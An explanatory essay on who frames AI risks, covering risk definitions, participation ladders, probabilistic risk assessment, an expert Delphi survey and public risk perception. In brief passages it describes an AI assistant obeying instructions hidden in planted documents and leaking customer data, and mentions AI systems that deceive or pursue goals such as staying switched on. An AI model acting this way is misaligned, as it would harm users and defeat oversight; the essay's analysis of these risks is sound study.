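# Who decides what counts as an AI risk: technical estimates and public participation

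## What does it mean to frame a risk, and who gets to do it?

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong with an activity, how likely that is and how bad the results would be. It grew into a discipline around nuclear power, commercial aviation, and oil and gas. Companies and governments now use its vocabulary for artificial intelligence (AI), including systems that sort job applications, answer customers or write software. Before estimating a risk, someone has to choose which harms to count, to whom, over what period, compared with what, and how much harm is too much. These choices, which no estimate can settle, form a risk frame. The people who choose the frame for an AI system are often not the people who live with the results, so who should choose it is now disputed.

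### Hazard, probability, severity and risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses the ocean as an example. Crossing it in a rowboat carries a great risk, while crossing it in a liner carries a small one, because the ship is a safeguard against the same hazard. Severity is how large the harm would be if it occurred. Probability is a number for how uncertain the harm is. Kaplan and Garrick treated probability as a degree of belief and used a lottery to define it. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being exactly as confident that it will happen as that a coupon drawn from a basket of 1,000 will be numbered 632 or lower.

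Kaplan and Garrick define a risk analysis as an answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each scenario *s* gets a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole list of these triplets, *R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}. Kaplan and Garrick rejected the popular formula "probability times consequence". A one-in-a-million chance of killing 1,000 people and a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one person both come to 0.001 expected deaths, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same risk.

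Specialists have not agreed on one definition of risk. A committee of the Society for Risk Analysis (2018) decided that a single agreed set of terms was unrealistic, and its glossary offers seven definitions of risk. One combines how severe an activity's consequences could be with how uncertain they are, judged by what they mean for "something that humans value". Under that definition, somebody has to decide what is of value before an analyst can assess a risk.

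Missing information can also make people disagree about a risk. Kaplan and Garrick described a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have seen no risk in reaching in, although anyone who knew about the snake would have. Telling him about it would end that disagreement. A disagreement about framing can continue even when two people have the same facts, because they may still count different things as damage.

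Three tasks follow once a frame is in place:

- Estimating the risk means describing the scenarios, their probabilities and their consequences, often from structured surveys of experts where no accident record exists.
- Judging whether the risk is acceptable means comparing the estimate with a limit, and often with the benefits.
- Acting on the risk means preventing it, reducing it, insuring against it or putting up with it.

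Suppose engineers estimate that a machine will injure 2 in every 100,000 workers each year. Someone has to set a limit to determine whether 2 is too many. The choice between fitting a guard and scrapping the machine depends on the cost and who pays it. A more precise estimate would help with both decisions, but people would still have to make them.

### The choices inside a frame

The engineers Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) argue in *Beyond the Triplet* that anyone who calls something a risk has already picked out certain consequences, a population and a timescale. Seven such choices matter most.

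- Outcomes: which effects count as harm. In 1987 two men in Brazil broke open a capsule of radioactive caesium. Four people died and 50 needed treatment, which looks like a local accident. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) adds the $20 million clean-up and a 50 percent fall in the wholesale value of the state's farm produce.
- People: whose harm counts. A total can look acceptable while the burden falls on those with the least power to avoid it.
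- Period: how far ahead to look. Slow or cumulative harms fit badly into a count of accidents.
- Baseline: what to compare with. When a company proposed a soil decontamination plant in Chester, Pennsylvania, state officials planned to estimate the extra health risk from that plant alone. Community representatives replied that the city, which already had two oil refineries and a trash incinerator, bore more than its share. The regional office of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then agreed to assess the city's pollution as a whole.
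- Unit of harm: what to count in. Safety analysts may report expected deaths per year or expected deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. A mine that halves its workforce can halve the yearly figure while each hour underground stays as dangerous as before.
- Limit: how much is too much. A decision-maker who commits not to exceed a certain level has set a risk tolerance.
- Burden of proof: who must show what. Under a precautionary rule, serious but uncertain harm is reason enough to hold back. Under the opposite rule, an activity continues until a critic proves the danger.

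Analysts also decide which options to compare, sometimes without noticing. The National Academies observe that American studies in the 1970s compared coal with nuclear power but left out slower growth in electricity demand.

### One AI agent, four risk registers

Careful people can reach very different conclusions about risk, as an invented case shows. An energy supplier replaces 240 of its 300 call-centre workers with an AI agent that talks to customers and can change their accounts. Four people each draw up a risk register, the standard list of what might go wrong and what to do about it.

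| Who writes it | Top entry | People and period | Baseline | Limit and burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer | The agent misses a report of a gas leak | Callers and their neighbours, during each call | The error rate of the human staff | No worse than the staff; the engineer must show this in tests |
| Data regulator | The agent reveals account details to the wrong caller | Everyone in the records, for as long as the company keeps them | The duties in data protection law | Compliance with the law; the company must demonstrate it |
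| Union | 240 people lose their jobs and the other 60 get only the hardest calls | Staff and their families, over several years | Jobs, pay and workload before the change | Whatever the members will accept; the company must justify each cut |
| Customer | A wrong bill takes weeks to correct because no person answers | The household, over a billing year | Last year's service | A person on the line within minutes; in practice the customer has to prove the mistake |

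Even with good measurement, the four lists would still differ. Suppose the supplier takes two million calls a year. Its staff used to miss 2 urgent safety reports in every 100,000 calls, and the agent misses 1. Missed reports fall from 40 a year to 20, so the engineer reports that the risk has halved. But suppose customers with strong accents make 100,000 of those calls and suffer 15 of the 20 misses. Human staff would have missed about 2 of their reports, so the risk to this group has risen more than sevenfold. The engineer's overall figure is still correct, but neither it nor the figure for this group is relevant to the risk at the top of the union's list.

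Whether a lost job belongs in a risk register depends on whose definition the assessor uses. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page in a university textbook, includes "loss of livelihoods" among the effects of a hazard. The Society for Risk Analysis defines harm as physical or psychological injury or damage, and damage as the loss of something desirable, so a lost job counts only if the analyst decides that it does.

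The registers still depend on facts. The agent either recognises reports of gas leaks or it doesn't, and a union vote cannot change that. Troxell and colleagues also insist that hazards are real and that probability limits what anyone can claim about them. The political choice is which hazards matter, for whom and for what decision.

### Who does the framing

Four groups shape the frames for AI systems, and they hold very different instruments.

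Developers build the systems, choose what to test before release, see the results first and decide whether to launch. A company that buys an agent and sets it to work, like the energy supplier, has some of this control too. Regulators can write definitions of harm into binding rules, demand documents and impose penalties, within the powers that legislators have given them. Evaluators are the testing firms, public institutes and academics who measure what a system does. They control the tests, and therefore which failures become visible, but they usually need a developer's permission or a legal power to get access. Affected communities are the people who bear a system's effects, whether or not they use it. They know things about those effects that nobody else does, and they can complain, bargain, sue, vote or refuse to take part, but they are seldom included when others decide how to frame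 a risk.

The order in which these groups act matters, because by the time the union sees the energy supplier's plan, the engineer may have finished testing against a limit that the company chose. In their account of engineering practice, Troxell and colleagues describe how influence also runs the other way, with what an institution can manage tending to determine what its analysts model.

### Degrees of participation

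Public participation can range from receiving a leaflet to holding a veto. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) ranked eight levels of participation by how much power citizens gained, using examples from American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes. She had advised the federal government on participation in one of these programmes, Model Cities.

On the two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to engineer support or to "cure" the people who attend. Arnstein called this non-participation. She called the next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism. People are given information, then asked for their views, then allowed to advise, but officials keep the right to decide. The top three rungs are degrees of citizen power. Citizens negotiate with officials in a partnership, hold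 most of the decision-making seats under delegated power, and run the programme under citizen control.

Some of her cases concern expertise. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, a planner proposed four small playgrounds for a white district and two for a black one, in a neighbourhood that was half black and half white. When black representatives objected, he gave a long technical account of costs per square foot. Most residents could not follow it, and they endorsed the plan, although federal observers could see fairer options within the budget. Consultation worked in Denver, where planners had assumed that poor residents needed lessons in consumer behaviour because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the planners dropped the lessons in favour of new credit institutions. Better data on prices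 would not have corrected the planners' mistake, because they had misread the problem.

In the call centre, an email announcing the agent is informing, and a staff survey is consultation. Giving the union two seats on a committee of ten would be placation, and requiring the union's consent before the agent goes live would be partnership. If the company runs the survey after signing the contract, critics call it participation-washing, meaning consultation that makes a decision look legitimate but could not have changed it.

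Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder simplifies. Neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, and real programmes might need 150 rungs. She also left out the obstacles to reaching the higher rungs, including officials' racism and paternalism and the difficulty of organising a representative group. Rowe and Frewer's *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* sorts the same activities by the flow of information. Information flows from the sponsor to the public in communication, from the public to the sponsor in consultation, and both ways in participation. Their scheme is better for judging how well an exercise conveyed information, while Arnstein's is better for judging whether it shifted power. Neither a high rung nor full control guarantees a sound decision, and a citizens' board could still misjudge the danger of a gas leak.

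### Three reasons to involve the public

*Towards inclusive social appraisal* (Stirling, Hayes and Delborne, 2018), a paper on the governance of synthetic biology, sorts the aims of people who organise participation into three kinds.

The substantive reason for public participation is that it can lead to better decisions, as it did in Denver. Stirling and colleagues cite evidence that facilitated discussion with broad groups improves hazard identification. The normative reason is that people have a democratic right to a say in what others impose on them, even when their say doesn't improve the decision. The instrumental reason is that participation can help achieve an end already chosen, for instance by winning trust, securing acceptance or spreading blame.

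The test of success depends on the aim. If the energy supplier wants a better register, it should ask whether the union and the customers added entries that the engineer had missed. If it recognises a right to take part, it should ask whether everyone affected had a fair chance to influence the outcome. If it wants acceptance, a consultation can succeed without changing anything. Most organisers have mixed motives, so their stated reason is weak evidence of their aim. Whether any answer from the public could have changed the plan is better evidence.

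### The dispute

Few people want the public to calculate failure rates. The disagreement is about who should settle what the calculation is for.

On one view, experts should define and estimate risks, and elected governments should decide what to do about them. The American model is a 1983 National Research Council report, known as the Red Book, which distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Specialists were still praising that separation in 1994, according to Times Higher Education's *Welcome pointer for the politics of danger*. There are good reasons for this view. Others can check a numerical estimate, whereas a qualitative one may amount to an adjective such as "small", as Paté-Cornell points out in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025). Keeping the estimators away from the decision makes it harder for anyone to order a convenient answer. Psychologists have found that lay judgements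 of risk often follow dread and memorable events more than probability. And elections give every adult citizen a vote, while consultations favour people with time and organisation. Even Fiorino, then an EPA adviser who wanted more participation, conceded in *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989) that the participation movement of the 1960s and 1970s had strengthened organised interest groups and replaced discussion with litigation.

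Advocates of wider participation answer that the separation leaves the most important choices to experts, outside voters' control. Nobody in Chester elected an official to decide whether to assess one plant or the whole city. Different definitions of risk tend to favor different remedies, which is why Slovic (1999), in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, called defining risk "an exercise in power". Expertise does not reliably reduce political conflict either. Fiorino recounts two studies of local conflicts, over a nuclear plant in New York State and a runway in Boston, in which people trusted whichever experts supported their own position.

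The positions are closer than the slogans suggest. In the 1980s the EPA kept risk assessment separate from risk management, but it acknowledged that scientific assumptions could change a result and opened those assumptions to public scrutiny. Troxell and colleagues want affected people involved before the assessment begins, but would still give experts a privileged role in technically demanding fields. Stirling and colleagues consider the public essential to defining the problem, what is worth protecting and how much risk is acceptable. They see a much smaller role for the public in calculating probabilities, and knew of no case in which anyone had elicited probabilities from stakeholders with the formal methods used for experts.

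The two camps still disagree about whether a government can settle the value questions in advance. If it can, a parliament could decide which outcomes and people to consider and how much risk to accept, and leave the rest to specialists. The National Academies thought it could not, because they found judgements at every step, from formulating the problem to summarising the results. They wanted deliberation, in which people discuss evidence and opposing reasons, to run alongside the analysis from the start. If they are right, parliament's instructions won't cover every choice, and somebody will have to make the remaining ones. The case for experts is weakest here, because in practice that person may be a company's engineer. But advocates of participation still have to explain who takes part, who selects them and what their conclusions bind. Fiorino found that the writing on public deliberation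 offered a vision without the institutions to carry it out.

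## What can probability estimates settle, and what do they leave open?

When people agree on what counts as harm but disagree about how much of it to expect, probability estimates are the best tool for settling the disagreement. They cannot settle how much one kind of harm matters compared with another. Studies of AI risk often combine answers to both questions in a single score, so readers have to work out which part comes from evidence and which from judgments about how much each harm matters.

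### The case for numbers

If an engineer puts the chance of a failure at 1 in 200 a year instead of calling it "unlikely", a manager can compare that figure with the one for a rival system or last year's version. A regulator can set a limit in the same terms. Aircraft designers, for example, work to requirements as strict as a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

Numerical estimates are also open to correction. If events that a forecaster rates at 5 percent happen half the time, the forecaster's estimates are too low. Rare disasters don't provide that kind of record, so critics have to examine the reasoning instead. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) requires assessors to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, so that a critic can dispute one step and see how much the answer changes.

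Estimating probabilities can also keep people from overlooking likely dangers in favor of vivid ones. An AI system that helps to design a virus is easier to picture than one that gives millions of people slightly worse medical advice. The virus may still deserve more attention, but the reason should be its probability and severity. Specialists can have this bias too, and Wisakanto and colleagues complain that AI assessments keep returning to commonly discussed risks. Their method requires assessors to examine a system feature by feature and estimate the probability of the risks they find. They concede that ready-made examples can also limit which risks assessors think of.

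Refusing to estimate probabilities is also risky, because a new technology has no accident record and a government that waits for one may act too late.

### Probabilistic risk assessment, step by step

In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts break each possible accident into a sequence of events and estimate the probability of each one. The method gained prominence during the Apollo space programme. Nuclear engineers use it to find the sequences that could damage a reactor core, so they can add safeguards at critical points.

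It is harder to apply to AI. Analysts of a power grid can combine the failure rates of generators, transformers and cables, but a modern AI model doesn't divide into parts like these, and further training can change how it behaves. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore use structured judgement and broad bands where an engineer would use measured failure rates. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a feature of the system. The assessor works through four groups: what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of life it could affect.
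2. Ask how that feature could cause harm. The assessor holds the other features fixed and supposes that this one is as strong as it plausibly could be. The system might do harm by succeeding at something nobody wants, by failing at something people do want, or by a mixture of the two.
3. Draw the chain from cause to harm. The assessor can start from a capability and ask where it leads, or start from a harm and ask what would have to happen first.
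4. Grade the severity on six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic. Each level has reference points for deaths, economic damage, environmental damage and other harms.
5. Grade the likelihood in one of nine bands. The top band covers odds between 1 in 1 and 1 in 10, and the bottom one covers anything rarer than 1 in a trillion.
6. Look up the result. A fixed table turns each pair of grades into a risk level from 0 to 9, and a report card gives the highest level for each group of features.

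In the fifth step, the assessor multiplies conditional probabilities along the chain. In a simple case of misuse, the formula is:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose, for example, that there is a 1 in 10 chance this year that an attacker slips a false document into the files an AI assistant consults. Testers find that the assistant obeys instructions hidden in such documents 30 percent of the time. If it obeys, there is a 1 in 5 chance that customers' data reaches the attacker. The probability of a leak this way is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.006, or about 1 in 170. If a new filter cuts the 30 percent to 3 percent, the probability falls to about 1 in 1,700, and anyone can trace the drop to the filter.

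The calculation's reliability depends on its inputs. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle to tell very low probabilities apart, that nobody can properly validate an estimate for something that has never happened, and that a second team might not reproduce the first team's result. They also warn that assessors with the wrong incentives could badly distort the estimates. In 2025 their tool was an early spreadsheet in its first user tests, so it had no track record.

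The procedure also involves choices that test results don't determine. When team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, the report uses the highest estimate, which favours caution and so takes a position on the burden of proof. The report card gives only the highest level in each group, so one severe scenario gets the same score as twenty. The severity scale equates some number of deaths with some sum of money. Whoever commissions the assessment can choose the categories for the results. Wisakanto and colleagues defend their broad, rough approach by preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, but someone still has to decide which question is right.

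### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports expert judgements on social as well as technical harms. The team, based at MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their ratings after seeing how the others answered and why. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

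The study covered 24 risks, including fraud, discrimination, unemployment, environmental damage and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The list came from a taxonomy that condensed 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated only the subjects they said they knew, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

Every expert estimated how severe each risk would be over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue as they are and add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

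The five levels came from a severity rubric that rated different kinds of harm on a common scale. It covered ten areas: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, rights, democratic norms and privacy.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
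| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Panellists needed two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Saeri and colleagues recruited them through invitations, referrals, professional networks and self-nomination. Some panellists did not give a region or an employer, so the shares below are of those who did.

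| Region | Experts | Employer | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 91 (43.1%) | University | 102 (44.9%) |
| Europe | 76 (36.0%) | Other research organisation | 54 (23.8%) |
| Asia | 17 (8.1%) | Other company | 30 (13.2%) |
| Oceania | 15 (7.1%) | Other organisation | 20 (8.8%) |
| Middle East | 6 (2.8%) | Government | 12 (5.3%) |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3 (1.4%) | Frontier AI company | 9 (4.0%) |
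| Africa | 2 (0.9%) | | |
| Other | 1 (0.5%) | | |

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose models. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study by Saeri and colleagues and reviewed its design, but the researchers report that the bank did not influence the data or the findings.

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, came highest at 21.5 percent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0 percent and the centralisation of power at 18.0 percent. Mitigation lowered the expected severity of every risk, but five stayed above 10 percent:

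- dangerous capabilities, at 12 percent
- weapons and cyberattacks, at 12 percent
- environmental harm, at 12 percent
- inequality and unemployment, at 11 percent
- power centralisation, at 11 percent

These figures are averages of people's beliefs, and people disagree sharply about how likely catastrophe is. Saeri and colleagues also warn against reading them as the chance that at least one catastrophe will happen, because the risks are probably linked. Expected numbers can still be added when events are linked, so eighteen risks at 10 percent or more each imply an average of at least 1.8 catastrophic outcomes by 2030, although one disaster could count under several headings. That is a bold forecast, and people will be able to check it within a few years if the world carries on as usual.

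The panel also rated AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as consumers and employees subject to AI decisions, as the most vulnerable. It put most of the responsibility on general-purpose AI developers and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. Panellists may have been consumers and employees too, but Saeri and colleagues surveyed them as specialists, not as members of the vulnerable groups.

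### How the frame affected the results

The authors accept that harms on the same level of their rubric may not be equally bad, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong beside 100 million deaths instead of 1 million. While testing the survey on six experts, they raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. As a result, a loss of $50 billion, which would have been a catastrophe under the old threshold, no longer fits any level.

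Panellists also read the scale differently. One who commented on cyberattacks took the threshold to be $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading $100 billion over five years, and argued that attacks involving AI already exceeded it. Someone who pictured a single disaster would have been answering a different question. Another panellist asked whether to measure harm in absolute terms or against a world without AI, and gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. The formula looks harmful compared with an accurate blood test, but less so if those patients' insurance would never have paid for the test.

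There was no separate column for work, so panellists who wanted to count lost jobs had to convert them into something else, usually money. One objected that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the $100 billion total would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole were flourishing. The conversion also gives less weight to job losses among lower-paid workers. If a million call-centre workers earning $30,000 each lost a year's work, the total would be $30 billion, which is below the catastrophic threshold.

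There was also no column for harm to AI systems. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and cautioned that its low scores did not mean the experts thought it unimportant.

The ranking was different when all the experts simply chose up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by power centralisation with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent. Relying too heavily on AI ranked eighth as a concern but only twentieth for severity. The experts may have been choosing vivid risks outside their own fields, which would support the case for careful estimation, or they may have cared about something that the rubric missed. Saeri and colleagues offer both explanations, but their data cannot distinguish between them.

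Forecasting tournaments, in which participants predict defined events, have given far lower figures. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2030. One of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi panel's definition required only 1 million deaths, or a large enough loss of money, rights or privacy. These definitions differ so much that the figures don't contradict each other, but they may not explain the whole gap. Specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled general forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. A figure such as "10 percent" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how catastrophe was defined and who was on the panel.

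### Weighing deaths against jobs

Suppose that everyone accepted the probabilities and the definitions. A ranking of different harms would still need something else, as two invented risks show.

Risk A is a 1 percent chance of 1,000,000 deaths, so its expected loss is 10,000 deaths. Risk B is a 50 percent chance that 2,000,000 people lose their jobs, so its expected loss is 1,000,000 jobs. To rank the two risks by expected harm, someone has to choose what fraction of a death one lost job counts as.

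| Weight of one lost job | Risk A | Risk B | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 of a death | 10,000 | 1,000 | A |
| 0.01 of a death | 10,000 | 10,000 | Equal |
| 0.05 of a death | 10,000 | 50,000 | B |

The ranking of the two risks reverses when a lost job is counted as 0.01 of a death. Better evidence about how likely the two events are can move that threshold. If Risk A turned out to be twice as likely, for example, the two risks would be equal at 0.02. But such evidence can't determine whether a lost job is worth more or less than a hundredth of a death.

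Research can reduce the problem, for example by showing how long people stay out of work and how many become ill or die as a result. If one lost job in 1,000 led to a death, Risk B would include 1,000 expected deaths, and everyone could count those in the same unit. But the lost income, status and bargaining power would still need a weight. Researchers could ask people what weight they would choose, but someone would have to decide whom to survey and what to do when the answers conflicted.

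An analyst can decline to choose a weight and report deaths and jobs separately. This is honest and fits Kaplan and Garrick's view that a risk is a list of scenarios rather than a single product. But an official who can address only one of the two risks still has to pick. If the official is trying to reduce expected harm, picking Risk A implies a weight of no more than 0.01, whether or not anyone writes it down. Formal methods for combining criteria can make the weight explicit, but people have to supply it.

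The Delphi rubric implies such weights. Its threshold for catastrophe is 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which works out at $100,000 per death. On that scale, an engineer's lost salary for a year counts as much as a death, which is 100 times the weight at which Risk B overtakes Risk A. At the top of the "substantial" level, the rate is about $1 million per death. Saeri and colleagues did not mean to set an exchange rate between deaths and money, and they say that the levels may not match, but anyone who ranks the 24 risks by their severity scores is using one.

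### Can expert estimates include labour and power?

In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate, because how safe a system is in use depends on the organisations, workers and power relations around it as well as on its design. They called for a sociotechnical approach, which considers all of these together. They also argued that no group of experts, and especially not technologists alone, should decide which risks count.

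Defenders of expert estimation can reply that experts can include labour and power among the risks they assess. The Delphi panel did so, and both were among the five risks that stayed above 10 percent with mitigation. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the organisers' summary of the study, suggests that some of these risks may call for remedies that are not purely technical, such as competition policy and labour protections.

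This is a good reply to anyone who thinks estimation must ignore social harm, but it doesn't answer Lazar and Nelson's point about who decides. Specialists chose both the 24 categories, one of which combines lost jobs, worse jobs and inequality, and the rubric, which has no column for work. Saeri and colleagues accept that experts may find it easier to match the thresholds to security disasters than to gradual social and economic change. Call-centre workers might have put the permanent loss of their bargaining power at the top of the scale. But they would have had no special insight into the odds of a cyberattack, and their own list would have had gaps too. Their absence is therefore a reason to include more people in discussing the rubric, not to throw out the estimates.

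Experts do not share a single frame either. Field (2025), in *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. Of the respondents, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. A single survey cannot show whether learning about these ideas makes people worry or worry leads people to read about them.

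The same split appears in the Delphi comments on the risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals. Some panellists replied that such systems have no goals of their own, while others thought the systems' capacity for deception was already well demonstrated. Experiments can help with that disagreement because it is partly about how the systems behave.

Saeri and colleagues think disputes about who is vulnerable are largely factual, while disputes about who is responsible are largely about values. One panellist argued that the companies that adopt chatbots should protect call-centre workers, and that the makers of chatbots have no more duty to do so than the makers of solar cells have to protect coal miners. Another thought cloud providers bore much of the responsibility for worsening inequality, because they favoured large customers over small firms when computing power was scarce. These panellists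 could agree on how many jobs will be lost and still disagree about who, if anyone, owes the workers something.

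## When experts and the public rank risks differently, is one side mistaken?

In the late 1980s the EPA compared how its own experts and the American public ranked environmental problems. As Sunstein (2001) recounts in *The Laws of Fear*, the public's top five health concerns included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents, industrial pollution of waterways and hazardous waste sites. The experts gave none of these a high rating, but gave high ratings to indoor radon and indoor air pollution, which the public ranked lowest. The agency noted with concern that its policies and spending seemed to follow the public's list instead of its experts'.

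One group may be wrong about the dangers, or the two may be answering different questions. Research on earlier technologies, such as nuclear power, suggests that both happen, sometimes in the same dispute.

### What people put up with

Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to infer how much risk the public would accept by looking at the risks it already lived with. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared activities by their deaths per hour of exposure and by a rough monetary measure of their benefit. He measured the benefit of voluntary activities, such as hunting and skiing, by what participants spent on them, and that of imposed activities, such as electricity supply, by what they added to people's incomes.

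Starr reported that people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as imposed risks that bring the same benefit. By that ratio, someone who skis at a one-in-a-million risk of death per hour would tolerate only a one-in-a-billion risk from a power station that benefited them equally. He also found that the accepted risk rose with about the cube of the benefit, so people might accept eight times the danger from an activity that was twice as beneficial. If he was right, a smoker who objects to a nuclear reactor may still understand the odds.

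Starr's method is weak because it treats whatever people put up with as accepted. He counted about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt conventional power station and used that figure as a yardstick for nuclear power. Those deaths might reflect a considered balance between lives and electricity, but they might equally show that the people at risk had no way to object. In *Revealed Preferences*, a commentary on Starr's figures, Otway and Cohen (1975) also treated society's preferences as an important input to decisions about large technologies, but they pointed out that surveys could identify them.

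### What people say when asked

Psychologists took up the survey approach and called it psychometric because it measures attitudes with rating scales. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues began with *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), and Slovic summarised a decade of results in *Perception of Risk* (1987). In the 1978 study, participants judged how risky 30 activities and technologies were overall. They also rated each on nine scales, including how voluntary the risk was, how much control people had over it, how new it was, whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether they could think about it calmly or dreaded it.

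Slovic reported separate rankings for members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), students, members of a business and community service club, and professional risk assessors. Rank 1 is the riskiest.

| Activity or technology | League members | Students | Club members | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
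| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts' rankings closely followed how many people each activity killed in a year. The lay rankings did not, only partly because people didn't know the death toll. League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an ordinary year, yet ranked it as the greatest risk. Some of them were thinking of one disastrous year. But few of the 30 activities could cause a disaster on that scale, so the thought of disaster explains only some of the gap between lay rankings and death counts.

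Slovic and his colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups ratings that tend to rise and fall together. They found two main factors in a larger set of 81 hazards. Hazards scored high on "dread" if people saw them as uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, often fatal and unfairly distributed, and high on "unknown" if people saw them as new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to cause harm. Nuclear power scored high on both. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. When a diverse group of Americans rated the original 30 hazards almost 40 years later, the order was practically the same, and dread had become more influential.

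The experts' ratings on the nine scales resembled everyone else's. They agreed that nuclear power was involuntary, dreaded and potentially catastrophic, but those qualities had little effect on how risky they judged it. If "risk" meant expected deaths to the experts and grounds for concern to the League members, the experts' rank of 20 and the League members' rank of 1 do not contradict each other. Slovic concluded that lay people sometimes lacked information but had a richer idea of risk. There were only 15 experts and the lay groups were also small, so the exact ranks matter less than the pattern.

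### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Rating scales cannot show whether lay people know something that experts have missed. The best-known example of such knowledge comes from the hills of northern England. In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl reactor accident onto British uplands. Officials said it would have no effect. On 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in Cumbria and several other areas. It promised that the ban would last three weeks, then extended it indefinitely.

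The prediction had a reasonable basis. Lambs lose half their caesium about every 12 days, as Nisbet (2026) explains in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*. One early sample of Cumbrian lamb measured 1,500 becquerels per kilogram, a unit of radioactivity, against a limit of 1,000. At that rate, that level would have fallen below the limit in about a week if the lambs ate no more caesium. Government scientists assumed they wouldn't, because caesium binds to clay in soil and stays out of the grass. But the hills had acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays mobile, so it passed into the grass and back into the lambs.

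Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, drew on long interviews with the farmers. It was scientists, not farmers, who found the mistake about the soil, over the next two years, while trying to explain why the readings stayed high, although some ecologists told Wynne that they had warned the government at the time. But the farmers did know about sheep. When scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether a mineral called bentonite would reduce contamination, the farmers warned that animals used to roaming the open hills would lose condition and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning, then quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but one farmer said that the valley would have been "reduced to a desert in days".

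Neither side was entirely right about the source of the caesium. Many farmers blamed Sellafield, the nearby nuclear complex where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists insisted that it came from Chernobyl, citing the ratio of two caesium isotopes, which was about two to one in fresh fallout and about ten to one in Sellafield's older material. They later admitted that only about half came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

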